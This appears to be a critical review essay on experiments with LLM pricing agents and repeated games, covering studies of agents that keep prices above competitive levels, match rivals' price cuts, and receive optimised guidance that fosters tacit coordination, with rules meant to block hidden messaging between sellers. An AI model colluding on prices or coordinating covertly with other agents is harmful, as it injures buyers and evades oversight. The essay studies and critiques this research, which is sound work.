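What an agent writes in its plan may not affect the price it then sets, so Fish and colleagues tested whether it does with a method they call implantation. They reset a finished run to the start of an early period, between the 2nd and the 13th. They replaced one agent's plan with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, such as advice against drastic price cuts, and emptied its file of insights so that nothing there would contradict the new plan. They left the market record unchanged. The agent then set a new price, which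 they compared with its original price for that period. They did this for every combination of 42 runs, two agents, 12 periods and three sentences, which gave 3,024 new prices.

Prices with the implanted sentence were 0.039 higher on average than the originals (0.058 for P2 agents and 0.020 for P1 agents). Fish and colleagues suggest that the sentence adds less for P1 agents because they already tend to avoid price wars. The researchers also implanted four sentences that recommended undercutting, which lowered prices by 0.038, with the larger effect on P1 agents.

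The second set of sentences is an important control because removing an agent's own plan and insights could change its price whatever replaced them. For instance, the old plan may have included a price to test next. Both treatments removed the same text from the same runs, but prices moved in opposite directions, so the difference of 0.077 between them must come from the recommendations in the sentences. Without a third treatment that implants a neutral sentence, we can't tell how much of the 0.039 is due to the concern about price wars.

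Implanting a written concern about price wars can therefore raise a GPT-4 agent's price, but this does not establish that such concerns kept prices high in the original runs. The effect is less than a tenth of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices. It was measured only on the next price and in the first 13 periods, while the main results come from the last 50. Agents also rarely wrote such sentences unprompted, and the 3,024 prices come from only 42 independent runs. An agent may also avoid price cuts for fear of retaliation even if its rival would never retaliate.

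### Do the agents reward and punish?

For evidence of actual retaliation, Fish and colleagues turned to the prices in the original runs. They estimated how each price depends on the two prices of the period before:

price = constant + *g* × own previous price + *h* × rival's previous price + error.

The constant differs by firm and run. A positive *h* means an agent tends to lower its price after its rival lowers its own, and to raise it after its rival does. A positive *g* means such changes persist for several periods. Garra later repeated the analysis on DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, with the same instructions and number of runs.

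| Agents, periods 101–300 | *g*, own previous price (standard error) | *h*, rival's previous price (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with P1 | 0.484 (0.102) | 0.103 (0.046) |
| GPT-4 with P2 | 0.280 (0.083) | 0.022 (0.013) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with P1 | 0.919 (0.037) | 0.077 (0.034) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with P2 | 0.829 (0.040) | 0.165 (0.040) |

Fish and colleagues read the GPT-4 results as consistent with a reward–punishment scheme that is steeper and lasts longer under P1, the text that produced the higher prices, but the estimated punishment is small. If the rival cuts its price by 0.10, a P1 agent responds on average with a cut of 0.01, about half of which remains a period later. A firm that drops from the monopoly price to its best reply of 1.66 for one period and then returns would gain 0.075 and lose about 0.026 in total from the estimated reaction, roughly a third of the gain.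 The regression averages over ordinary price movements, so it may understate the reaction to a drastic cut, but it does not establish that undercutting is unprofitable.

A positive *h* can also occur without punishment. When a rival cuts its price, a firm loses customers, and the price that maximises its current profit falls too. Tran and Yu calculate that a firm considering only current profit would follow 0.29 to 0.44 of a rival's cut in this market. The GPT-4 estimates are well below that range, although they come from a regression on past prices, which is not quite the same measure as a direct reaction to a cut.

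Garra's results weaken the punishment reading further. DeepSeek-V3.1 also responded positively to its rival under both texts, but its response was larger under P2, where prices were lower, which is the reverse of the other model's order. The same was true in earlier periods, before prices had settled. In the table, the difference between P1 and P2 is less than two standard errors for each model, so neither order is firmly established. Still, if this coefficient measured the threat that sustains high prices, it should be larger where prices are higher, and the estimates fit that pattern for only one of the two models.

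The agents' writing fits the original account better. DeepSeek agents given P1 wrote 73.5% of the sentences about avoiding price wars, while those given P2 wrote 69.7% of the sentences about starting or escalating one. Garra could not afford to repeat the implantation, so this association remains descriptive.

A direct test of retaliation requires a forced price cut. Tran and Yu copied running markets, made one agent in the copy cut its price by 10%, and compared the rival's next price with its price in the undisturbed market. GPT-5.2 agents using Fish and colleagues' protocol matched the cut in full, with an average response of 1.01 per unit. This is much stronger evidence of retaliation than the regression. But only two of the eight markets had cartel-like outcomes, and the test could not determine whether the cut was profitable. The matching was too consistent to have come from those two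 markets alone, so GPT-5.2 apparently matches price cuts whether or not there is a profitable arrangement to protect. Agents based on a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, matched only 0.23 of the cut, no more than a firm without any strategy would.

### Three attempts to bring prices down

Garra mainly wanted to find out what would lower prices. In the full DeepSeek repeat without any intervention, 76% of P1 runs ended above the Nash price, but only 29% of P2 runs did, and the average P2 price was below the Nash price. Garra then tried three interventions, with seven runs for each text.

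One intervention added a sentence warning that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and may penalise sustained high prices. Another deducted expected damages from each firm's profit. The deduction grew with the amount customers had overpaid and with the probability of detection, which depended on how far prices had stayed above Nash. The agents saw only the reduced profit, not the rule behind it. The third added another seller, a simple program that picked a random price close to the two-firm Nash price.

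| Intervention | Average price with P1 | Average price with P2 | Price scale, P1 | Price scale, P2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 1.432 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | 1.290 | −0.37 | −0.57 |

For the last row Garra recalculated both benchmarks, because a third seller lowers the Nash price to 1.389 and the monopoly price to 1.563.

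The warning removed over half of the excess under P1, while damages removed most of it. After either intervention the difference between P1 and P2 was no longer statistically significant, but seven runs per text may be too few to detect it. The damages rule requires a regulator to know the Nash price, which is easy to calculate in a simulation and very hard in a real market. The third seller had the largest effect, but it pushed prices below the competitive level rather than simply restoring competition. Garra notes that it changes demand as well as disrupting any coordination between the two LLM agents, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

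The damages treatment gives another reason to distrust the regression. P1 agents still responded strongly to their rival's previous price (coefficient 0.43), even though their prices were almost at the Nash level. Garra concludes that such a response may only reflect two firms adjusting together around a lower price.

### From engineered to emergent

Fish and colleagues call the high prices autonomous collusion, but people chose the instructions, the information and the model. These contributions can be ranked from most to least deliberate.

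The most explicit prompt is an instruction to collude, and an agent that follows it reveals nothing about its own tendencies. A shared objective, such as telling both agents to maximise their joint profit, is less explicit but still makes high prices the correct solution to the task. The agents in this experiment are given neither. Each works for its own user and is not told to consider the rival's profit.

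Wording that favours high prices is a less deliberate influence, and it clearly matters here. Fish and colleagues defend their texts as lay instructions that an ordinary merchant might write. They imagine a cautious merchant who asks ChatGPT whether it would collude, and they print a reply saying that it would not. Several such merchants could act in good faith and still end up with collusive prices. This is a good argument that nobody need intend the outcome, but an instruction can still cause it. A firm that tried several texts and kept the most profitable one might arrive at something like P1 without thinking about collusion. Later experiments automate this process with prompt optimisation.

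The environment also contains hints, such as the statement that no customer would pay more than a certain price, which is set at 2.34 times the monopoly price, or $4.51 when a unit costs $1. Fish and colleagues drew the multiple at random from a range of 1.5 to 2.5. They argue that the choice is harmless because a seller charging 1.5 times the monopoly price would earn less than 5% of the revenue available at the monopoly price, even if its rival's price were extremely high. (The demand formula gives just under 5% of the *sales* and about 7% of the revenue, which hardly affects the argument.) They add that commercial pricing tools let sellers set a maximum price.

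This defence shows that the ceiling is realistic and does not change the best price, but a language model may still use it as a starting point. In the first period an agent has no sales data, and the cost and the ceiling are the only prices in the message. In another sample message that Fish and colleagues print, the rival opened at 2.76, almost exactly halfway between cost and ceiling. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), which used the same market and P1, fresh agents opened near the ceiling. Two sellers that start far above the monopoly price will both earn more as they lower their prices together, until they reach it. If they stop searching there, prices stay high without any threat of punishment.

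An experimenter could test whether the price ceiling acts as a hint by changing only the ceiling. The Nash and monopoly prices would stay the same, so any change in the agents' prices would be due to the hint. Fish and colleagues used the same multiple for the ceiling throughout. Their changes of currency do not test for the hint, because the ceiling rises in proportion to everything else.

The way agents receive information and set prices can also affect the outcome. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs. In the first, agents worked much like those of Fish and colleagues, with a full price history and a new price every period. They kept prices high even when the products were identical and the cheapest seller took the whole market. In the second, agents received a summary of their results and chose a probability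 for each possible price, to be used for the next 25 periods. These agents moved towards the Nash price when they faced each other. The designs differ in several respects, so the comparison does not identify which difference matters, but it does show that the model and the wording of the instructions are not the only influences.

Whoever assembled GPT-4's training data was probably not thinking about pricing agents. Fish and colleagues leave open what in the model's training leads it to avoid price wars, since nobody can yet reliably trace such behaviour to particular documents. They point out that efforts to expose collusion could end up teaching it, because a model may learn from published antitrust cases and from research like their own.

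The comparison between models gives some reason to take this last influence seriously. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices in the same market, with the same ceiling, notes and instructions. With P2, which encourages undercutting, GPT-4 agents still settled well above the Nash price, while DeepSeek agents averaged slightly below it. The ceiling and the wording alone cannot explain this difference, so it must come from the models, and therefore at least partly from how their developers trained them.

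## Repeated games with changed wording: familiarity, random variation and sample size

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simpler setting than a pricing experiment for studying why wording matters, because a price can take almost any value and a single pricing run lasts hundreds of periods. In each round of the dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets 0. Defecting always scores more in the current round, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two sellers holding a high price face the same temptation to cheat, but cooperation in this game is not collusion because it harms nobody outside the game.

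LLMs' training text almost certainly includes this game, probably with the same payoffs, and textbooks give two conflicting lessons about it. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. But tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won well-known computer tournaments. A model that only recalls its training text could therefore score either high or low on cooperation.

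### The same player as prose, a list and a table

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that a claim about LLM agents should be no stronger than the checks behind it, and they use this game as one of their examples. In October, the same four researchers published a fuller analysis, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), which reports every comparison for four models. Since the team and the game are the same, the second paper is not an independent replication of the first.

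The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two copies of the same model played each other for ten rounds, with 30 runs per condition. The agents knew the number of rounds and saw the history of play. Their instructions included a persona to adopt, that of a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent and stays competitive. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona in three formats, as two sentences of prose, a bulleted list and a two-column table.

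GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version and 23.0% with the list. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 62 to 88 percentage points. The average payoff was 1.48 points per round lower with the list, which is most of the 2-point difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

| Change in the instructions | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
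| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona: prose to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: prose to table | −1.2 (n.s.) | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Game: standard to moral wording | +19.3 | +0.8 (n.s.) | −9.0 (n.s.) | +2.2 |
| Game: standard to risk wording | +4.7 (n.s.) | +3.3 | −7.5 (n.s.) | −6.7 |
| History: largest of six differences, either direction | 6.2 | 2.7 (n.s.) | 13.8 (n.s.) | 1.0 (n.s.) |

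The numbers are changes in the cooperation rate in percentage points, and "n.s." marks those that are not statistically significant.

The three personas differ slightly in content as well as format, although Ye and colleagues treat their content as the same. In the prose version, the player is told to adjust its strategy "while staying competitive", whereas the list has a separate command to stay strategic and competitive. That command could explain some of the drop in cooperation. But the table contains the same four phrases as the list, and GPT-5.2 agents who received the table cooperated 97% of the time, so for this model the phrases alone cannot explain the drop, and layout must matter. For Gemini, the list and the table had almost the same effect, so the new phrases may well be responsible.

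The moral wording calls the two actions cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. It made GPT-5.2 agents more cooperative but had no consistent effect across models. The risk wording misleadingly describes cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as riskier, when a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator may get nothing. Ye and colleagues also showed the history either as a table or in sentences, with or without summary statistics, and this had the smallest effect.

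One reason such small changes can have large effects is the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Ye and colleagues set it to 0.3, and low values exaggerate slight preferences. A model that would cooperate 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 does so 79% of the time at 0.3, while a 40% cooperation rate falls to 21%. A new layout that shifts the underlying preference by 20 percentage points can therefore shift behaviour by almost 60, assuming the model picks its action directly, without reasoning first. Malformed answers may also have had an effect, because the program recorded a defection if it could not read an answer after one retry. Any format that confused a model would therefore have lowered its cooperation score.

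Ye and colleagues propose that researchers list such choices before an experiment, decide which ones should not affect the conclusion, and vary those. The claim that GPT-5.2 agents are stable cooperators fails this test because it depends on the format of the persona. The gap between the two endings of Fish and colleagues' pricing instructions is harder to classify, because the endings differ in content as well as form and a real merchant might write either.

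### Fixed opponents and other LLMs

If one agent becomes slightly more inclined to defect, its partner may retaliate, and both may end up defecting for the rest of the game. Suppose two agents play ten rounds, each has a 1% chance of defecting in any round, and neither ever forgives a defection. Cooperation then lasts all ten rounds in 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of games. If the chance is 5%, it lasts in only 36%. Raising each agent's chance of defecting by four percentage points therefore lowers the share of fully cooperative games by 46 points.

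To see whether this happens with LLMs, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs: tit-for-tat, one that chooses at random, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. They then defined three quantities for any change in the instructions:

- S_fixed is the size of the change in the cooperation rate, ignoring its sign, averaged over the four programs.
- S_LLM is the size of the change when two LLM agents play each other and both receive the new version.
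- A = S_LLM − S_fixed.

Interaction between LLMs amplifies the effect of the change when A is positive and dampens it when A is negative. For GPT-5.2 and the switch from prose to list, S_fixed is 0.271 and S_LLM is 0.752, so A is 0.481 (95% interval 0.327 to 0.622). Claude Haiku 4.5 (A = 0.462) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.287) also showed amplification, while DeepSeek-V3.2 showed slight dampening (−0.087).

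The switch from prose to table had the opposite result for GPT-5.2. S_fixed was 0.589, but S_LLM was 0.012. Against the program that always cooperates, agents with the table earned 2 points per round more than agents with the prose. This is the full difference between the payoffs for defecting (5) and cooperating (3), so agents with the table must have defected in practically every round, and agents with the prose in practically none. Yet two agents with the table cooperated with each other almost all the time. An experimenter who tested only pairs of LLMs would have concluded that the table made no difference.

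Interaction may not be the only cause, because the instructions for the two kinds of game also differ. Agents facing a program were told that their opponent follows a fixed policy, while agents facing another LLM were told that it is a model with "the same prompt framing". A player who knows the opponent is similar has a reason to expect matching choices, whereas a player facing a fixed program has a reason to look for weaknesses. A cleaner comparison would use the same sentence about the opponent in both games.

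The choice of programs also affects S_fixed. Only tit-for-tat rewards cooperation, and against the other three, an agent that has worked out its opponent should always defect. Most of the games averaged in S_fixed are therefore ones in which defection is the best strategy, whereas two LLM agents can gain by cooperating. A comparison with tit-for-tat alone would come closer to measuring what a responsive partner adds.

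### Testing whether a model is recalling the game

None of these changes shows whether a model works out what to do or recognises the game. The simplest test for recognition is to rename the game. The moral and risk wordings drop the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", but they keep the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, which may be just as recognisable. Experimenters can also give the actions neutral labels, present the outcomes in a different order, or multiply all payoffs by the same number.

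Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied a game's baseline values of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which are twice the textbook ones, by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played ten-round games in English and Vietnamese, choosing between actions called Option A and Option B. Each setting had 40 games and 400 decisions. GPT-4o agents defected more as the values shrank, Mistral Large agents defected more as they grew, and Claude agents showed no clear pattern.

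Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change the best strategy, so an agent that reasons correctly should behave as before. So should one that recognises the game and recites an answer. Unchanged behaviour therefore rules out little beyond dependence on the particular numbers. If behaviour changes, as it did here, the agent is neither reasoning correctly nor reciting faithfully. It may also have misread the task. Huynh and colleagues introduce the values as payoffs but report the results as penalties, which agents should keep low. With the smallest values and Vietnamese instructions, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have maximised its penalties, which Huynh and colleagues count as defection.

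Generating new stories removes both the familiar numbers and the familiar text. *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to write short scenarios with the structure of a single-round prisoner's dilemma. The scenarios varied in topic, in whether the world was real or imaginary, and in whether the two parties were allies, enemies or neutral. For each combination, Llama wrote 100 scenarios without stating any payoffs. Three models chose between decisions A and B in each scenario. They saw it twice, once with the meanings of A and B swapped, to cancel out any preference for a letter.

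GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time, with neutral parties 61% and with enemies 44%. Llama's rates were 54%, 49% and 40%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated with allies 65% of the time and with neutral parties 53%. GPT-4o's average cooperation rate was 59% in both real and imaginary worlds, but the rates in the two could differ greatly in specific settings. Between allies in fifth-century politics, its rate was 98% in real-world scenarios and 37% in imaginary ones. The models sometimes identified the scenario as a prisoner's dilemma in their written reasoning, but their decisions varied just as much when they did.

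That last result is evidence against simple recitation, because a model repeating a stored answer to a game it recognised should have chosen more uniformly. However, a story without numbers may describe a different game. In one printed example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each decide whether to insist on strict loan conditions. If both do, they achieve moderate success, and if only one does, the other gains a "short-term reputation boost". A reader could easily judge that boost to be worth less than the joint success, and then cooperating is the better choice. Some of the variation between stories may therefore come from models responding sensibly to different games.

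A better way to separate recall from reasoning is to keep the familiar form and change the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong.

| One player's action and the other's | Textbook payoff | Version in which cooperating always pays | Version in which both gain from defecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate, other cooperates | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Defect, other cooperates | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Cooperate, other defects | 0 | 2 | 0 |
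| Defect, other defects | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the version where cooperating always gives the higher payoff, an agent that still defects is following the usual lesson to defect in a single round rather than the payoffs in the game. In the version where mutual defection is best for each player and for the pair, an agent that still cooperates is responding to the word "cooperate" or to training text about tit-for-tat. Repeating each version with neutral labels would show how much of the error comes from the words.

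Huynh and colleagues came close to such a test in another game. Three players each decide whether to put 10 points into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies by a factor *r* and divides equally. Each contributor therefore gets back 10*r*/3 points from its own contribution. The study used factors of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, which all return less than 10 points, so a player earns more by keeping its points. Contributions rose with the factor, which suggests that the agents paid some attention to it. A factor of 3.3 would have returned 11 points for every 10 contributed. An agent that still kept its points would have been repeating the standard lesson that selfish players don't contribute, even though contributing would have earned it more.

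### Recall of the standard pricing market

The pricing experiments raise a similar suspicion because many of them reuse one published market. Agents could recall that market, but its reuse doesn't show that they do. Fish and colleagues' agents weren't given the demand formula, so they could have recognised the market only from the cost. In the sample run, the sellers' prices also started far apart and took several periods to converge, which is not what one would expect from agents that already knew the answer. Recalling a price of 1.92 also cannot explain why the same instructions with a different ending produced an average of 1.69.

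Changing a parameter that the agents cannot see would test this directly. If μ, which measures how different the products are, rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the Nash price becomes about 1.80 and the monopoly price about 2.19. An agent that aimed for a remembered price of 1.92 would now be only a third of the way between them, while one that learned from its sales should keep adjusting its price. The test would detect a memorised price, but it would not detect a memorised general lesson, such as that price wars ruin both sides, because an agent can apply that lesson in any market.

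Reusing the same parameters also limits what the experiments can show together, even if no model has memorised anything. Ten papers that find high prices in this market provide evidence about that market, but little about whether the result depends on how similar the products are or how many customers would rather buy nothing.

### How much information a set of runs contains

A further possibility is that two conditions differ by chance. How likely that is depends on the number of independent observations. Fish and colleagues tested only one seller from each run because the two react to each other, but a second seller usually adds some information. Write *m* for the number of agents in each market and ρ for the correlation between them. A total of *n* observations then carries about as much information about the average as

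*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take four markets with two sellers each and a correlation of 0.8. The eight average prices are worth 8 / 1.8, or about 4.4 independent observations. At a correlation of 1 they would be worth four, because the second seller would add nothing. A test that treats them as eight understates the standard error by about a quarter, which makes chance differences look significant too often.

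The loss is greater for decisions within one game. Huynh and colleagues' 400 decisions per setting come from 40 games of ten rounds. If decisions in the same game had a correlation of 0.5, the 400 would provide about as much information as 73 independent decisions. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating one cooperation rate for each run and testing only those rates, so 30 runs count as 30 observations.

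Even when every run is independent, a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of how often agents collude. If three of five runs end in collusion, the estimated rate is 60%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions that works reasonably well with small samples, runs from 23% to 88%. Collusion might therefore occur in a minority of runs or in most of them. With 18 of 30 runs, the interval would narrow to between 42% and 75%. Comparing two conditions is harder still. If three of five runs end in collusion with one set of instructions and none of five with another, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.17, so a difference at least this large would be fairly common even if the instructions had no effect.

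The same holds for averages. With 30 runs, the interval around GPT-5.2's 75-point drop extends 13 points in each direction. With only five runs and the same variation between runs, it would extend about 44 points. A 75-point drop would probably still have been visible, but an effect the size of the moral wording's 19 points would have been indistinguishable from random variation.

### Pairs, several tests and seeds

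A paired comparison makes better use of the same runs. The experimenter matches each run in one condition with a run in the other that has the same starting circumstances, then tests whether the average difference within pairs is zero. Taking the difference cancels out anything that affects both runs equally. If the two runs in a pair have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their difference is a fifth of what it would be for unrelated runs. High correlation therefore makes a paired comparison more precise, even though it means that a second seller adds little information to an average.

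Ye and colleagues paired runs by giving both conditions the same simulation seed. How much this helps depends on what the seed controls. In games against the random program, a shared seed can give the agents in both conditions the same sequence of opponent moves. When two LLMs play each other, the seed fixes little except the order in which the program queries them. Tran and Yu matched their runs much more closely by copying a market mid-run and changing a single price, so that the two copies shared their whole history up to that point.

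Pairing does not correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, six independent comparisons have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive if nothing has any effect. Ye and colleagues correct for this with Holm's method. For six tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on until one fails, after which none of the rest count as significant. They apply the method separately to each model, each kind of change and each outcome. The paper contains 96 such comparisons for the two-LLM game, so a reader who picks the most striking one from the whole set has less protection against false positives than the method seems to offer.

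A significant result may also be trivial. DeepSeek's 1.3-point drop between prose and list is significant after correction, but it amounts to only eight decisions out of 600. Gemini's 13.8-point difference between two ways of showing the history is not significant, because its runs varied more. The 13.8-point figure is also not a fair estimate of the typical effect, because it is the largest of six differences and chance usually inflates the largest.

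A result can remain significant after correction for multiple tests and still fail to recur. Both papers by Ye and colleagues also simulate a social network of 100 agents who discuss AI regulation, and use two measures of how far agents interact mainly with others who share their opinion. In the position paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five increased this tendency on both measures (p = 0.014 and p = 0.003), while making agents active more often had no significant effect. The October paper reports the reverse for the same model, with activity having a significant effect on both measures and the number of posts on neither. The position paper did not correct its p-values, but the October paper's method, which groups three tests for each measure, would have left both results for the number of posts significant, at 0.042 and 0.009. Neither paper explains the reversal.

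One possible reason is that researchers cannot fully control a hosted model. The seed controls only the program on the researcher's own computer, while the LLM runs on the provider's servers. Some providers accept a seed with each request but don't guarantee identical answers. The servers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds at every step, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two words are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model writes. In a repeated game, the changed word may be a defection, which both agents then see in every later round. Providers can also update a model or the software around it without changing the model's name.

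Thirty seeds are therefore best understood as thirty fresh draws that no one can replay exactly. Researchers can still record the dated version of the model and keep every response, so that others can recheck the analysis. They can also alternate between conditions run by run, so that if the provider changes something partway through, it affects both conditions about equally.

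## Optimised prompts tested in held-out markets

In the LLM experiments described so far, a person wrote the agents' instructions. A firm can also automate this with prompt optimisation, in which one LLM reads how other agents performed and rewrites their instructions, usually several times. If this process led competing sellers to charge high prices, no person would have chosen the wording that caused them, and perhaps no person would have read it.

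In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Yingtao Tian of Sakana AI studied whether optimising a prompt can lead LLM agents to collude. Two agents compete as sellers, and an optimiser revises a meta-prompt, a page of general strategic guidance that both agents receive. Tian used GPT-5.2 throughout. The agents also behaved collusively in held-out markets, so Tian concludes that the optimiser discovered general principles of coordination.

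### How the optimiser revises the guidance

Tian took the market from Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, a set of tests of how well LLMs make economic decisions. In the original pricing task, one agent sets every price and has no rival. Tian split the market between two agents with one product each. Customers follow a nested logit rule, which sorts products into groups and treats products in the same group as closer substitutes. How attractive a product is depends on *a* − *p*/α, where *a* is its quality and *p* its price, and the seller's profit is

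profit = sales × (*p*/α − *c*),

where *c* is the cost of a unit. The higher α is, the less a given price puts customers off. Each product has its own α, which changes gradually during a run, so the best price keeps moving.

A market lasts 30 periods. Each agent sees its own past prices, costs, sales and profits, but only its rival's prices. It writes a short rationale with every price and can read its earlier rationales. Its basic instructions are to maximise its user's profit, to explore prices thoroughly "from low to high" and not to settle too early. They also advise against prices above a stated ceiling.

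In round 0, the agents have no further guidance. They play four training markets, and the optimiser then works through eight records, one for each agent in each market. It reads one record with the current guidance, rewrites the guidance, and uses the new version when it reads the next record. After the eighth revision, both agents receive the resulting guidance and play the four markets again. Three such rounds produce 24 revisions.

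The optimiser sees each agent's profit and can take it into account, but every revision goes into the prompt. The procedure has no step that compares profits before and after a revision and discards changes that lower them. "Optimised" therefore describes the optimiser's aim, and whether it succeeded has to be judged from the results.

### A ban on numbers, and advice to "ratchet"

Tian imposed two restrictions to prevent the optimiser from using the guidance as a secret channel between the sellers. The text may contain only ASCII characters (the plain letters, digits and punctuation of an English keyboard), which rules out invisible characters that could hide a message. It also may not mention specific prices, profits or other numerical values from the records. Without that rule, the optimiser could instruct both sellers in the guidance to charge 1.85. The ban on numbers also makes the held-out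 test more meaningful, because the guidance cannot contain a price from training.

Neither restriction prevents open coordination. Two competing sellers given the same instructions do not need a code, and a rule such as "follow your rival's price increases" contains no numbers or unusual characters.

The first revised prompt told the agents to consider their price relative to competitors', test prices in steps, and retreat if sales suddenly collapsed. Round 2 added the passage that sounds most like collusion, advising that when competitors' prices drift upward, the best response is often to "ratchet" upward too while keeping a stable discount or premium. By round 3, the prompt instead emphasised pricing clearly below the market leader. It told the agents to avoid matching a rival's price exactly, stop testing higher prices after a couple of weak results, and return to the range that had worked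 best. Tian sees tacit coordination in three of these ideas: stable discounts let prices move in parallel, avoiding ties reduces conflict, and both sellers learn to recognise the same limits.

The advice to ratchet also has an innocent explanation. Customers' choices and sellers' profits depend only on *p*/α, so if α rises by 10% for both products, both Nash prices rise by 10%. When α is rising, a seller who follows a rival's price increase may be pricing competitively. The advice is collusive only if it raises prices faster than the Nash price is rising.

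Pricing below the leader is hard to reconcile with collusion when both sellers have the same instruction. If each tried to stay 5% below the other's last price, their prices would fall from the monopoly price to the Nash price of the standard market in five or six periods. The agents' prices were stable, so they evidently didn't apply the advice that literally, which makes it difficult to say which part of the text had an effect.

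Some of the guidance does not fit the market. It warns of sudden drops in demand when a seller ties with a rival or becomes the most expensive, but under the nested logit rule demand changes smoothly with price. It also tells agents to track the lowest, median and highest competing price, which are all the same when there is only one competitor. GPT-5.2 may have based much of this guidance more on general knowledge of pricing than on the records of these markets.

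The guidance does state the profit formula correctly, including α, from round 2 onwards. Tian's list of what the agents observe doesn't include α, so the optimiser gave them part of the simulation's design that they would otherwise have had to infer. The ban covers only numbers, so it doesn't rule out the formula. This knowledge would carry over to any market built on the same formula, whether or not the agents had learned to coordinate.

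### The results and the case for general principles

Agents without guidance already charged supracompetitive prices in the training markets, so optimisation did not produce those prices. Tian reports that these agents' prices were unstable and that collusion was visible only in the aggregate. In these markets, the optimised guidance made prices steadier and the two sellers' profits more balanced. Total profit did not change significantly in any round, but the gap between each agent's profit and its monopoly profit was significantly smaller in round 3 than in round 0 (p = 0.0303).

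Tian then tested the optimised agents in four markets with different demand parameters. The agents again kept prices stable, and Tian describes their behaviour as similar to that in training. This is the evidence for general coordination principles rather than overfitting.

The best argument for Tian's conclusion combines the test with the ban on numbers. A Q-learning agent's table stores responses to particular prices, and Eschenbaum and colleagues found that such responses were useless with a new partner. The guidance in this study contains relative rules instead of prices, and it includes a warning that a price which worked best in the past may fail when the market changes. If agents with these rules coordinate in four new markets, the rules are a plausible reason. Unlike a Q-table, they are also readable by anyone.

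### What the test markets were compared with

The paper does not provide the evidence this argument needs, which is that the rules made a difference in the new markets. For those markets, it reports results only for the optimised agents and includes no statistical test. Agents without guidance also charged high prices in training, so they might have done the same in the new markets. In that case, the optimised agents would have carried over a tendency that GPT-5.2 had from the start.

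Baselines from other experiments cannot replace the missing one. Garra's baseline depended heavily on the instructions, and Keppo and colleagues found prices 57% above the competitive level with GPT-5-mini but only 22% above it with DeepSeek-R1. The baseline has to come from the same model, with the same basic instructions, in the same four test markets.

The number of repetitions is also unclear. Suppose Tian played each training market once per round and treated each agent's distance from monopoly profit as one observation. Round 0 and round 3 would then have eight observations each, and a p-value of 0.0303 would correspond to a *t* statistic of 2.41. But two sellers in the same market are not independent. In the extreme case where their distances were always equal, each round would have only four independent observations, and the same data would give a p-value of about 0.17.

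Correcting for several tests weakens the result further. Tian examined two measures over three rounds of revision. If that meant six comparisons with round 0, Holm's method would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.0083. If only the three comparisons of distance are counted, the threshold would be 0.0167. The p-value of 0.0303 is above both thresholds, and would be significant without correction only if Tian had planned that single comparison in advance. However, the agents played the same four markets in every round, so a paired test, which removes the differences between markets, might have produced stronger evidence than the paper's two-sample test.

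The paper prints one sequence of prompts, from round 0 to round 3. More runs with the final prompt would provide evidence only about that prompt. To support a claim about prompt optimisation in general, an experimenter would have to repeat the optimisation, because another series of 24 revisions might lead to quite different advice.

### Steadier profits without higher prices

Even if a larger experiment confirmed that agents came closer to their monopoly profits while total profit stayed the same, they might not be colluding more. In the standard market, if one seller charges 1.66 and the other 1.925, they earn 0.412 and 0.200. Each would earn 0.337 if both charged the monopoly price, so their profits are on average 0.106 away from the monopoly level, counting differences in either direction. If both instead charge 1.71, each earns 0.307. Total profit is almost unchanged, but the average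 distance falls to about 0.03.

On this measure, coordination has improved by more than two thirds, but the sellers have only divided the same profit more evenly. Buyers are better off, because the average price per unit sold falls slightly and the share of potential customers who buy rises from 84% to 86%.

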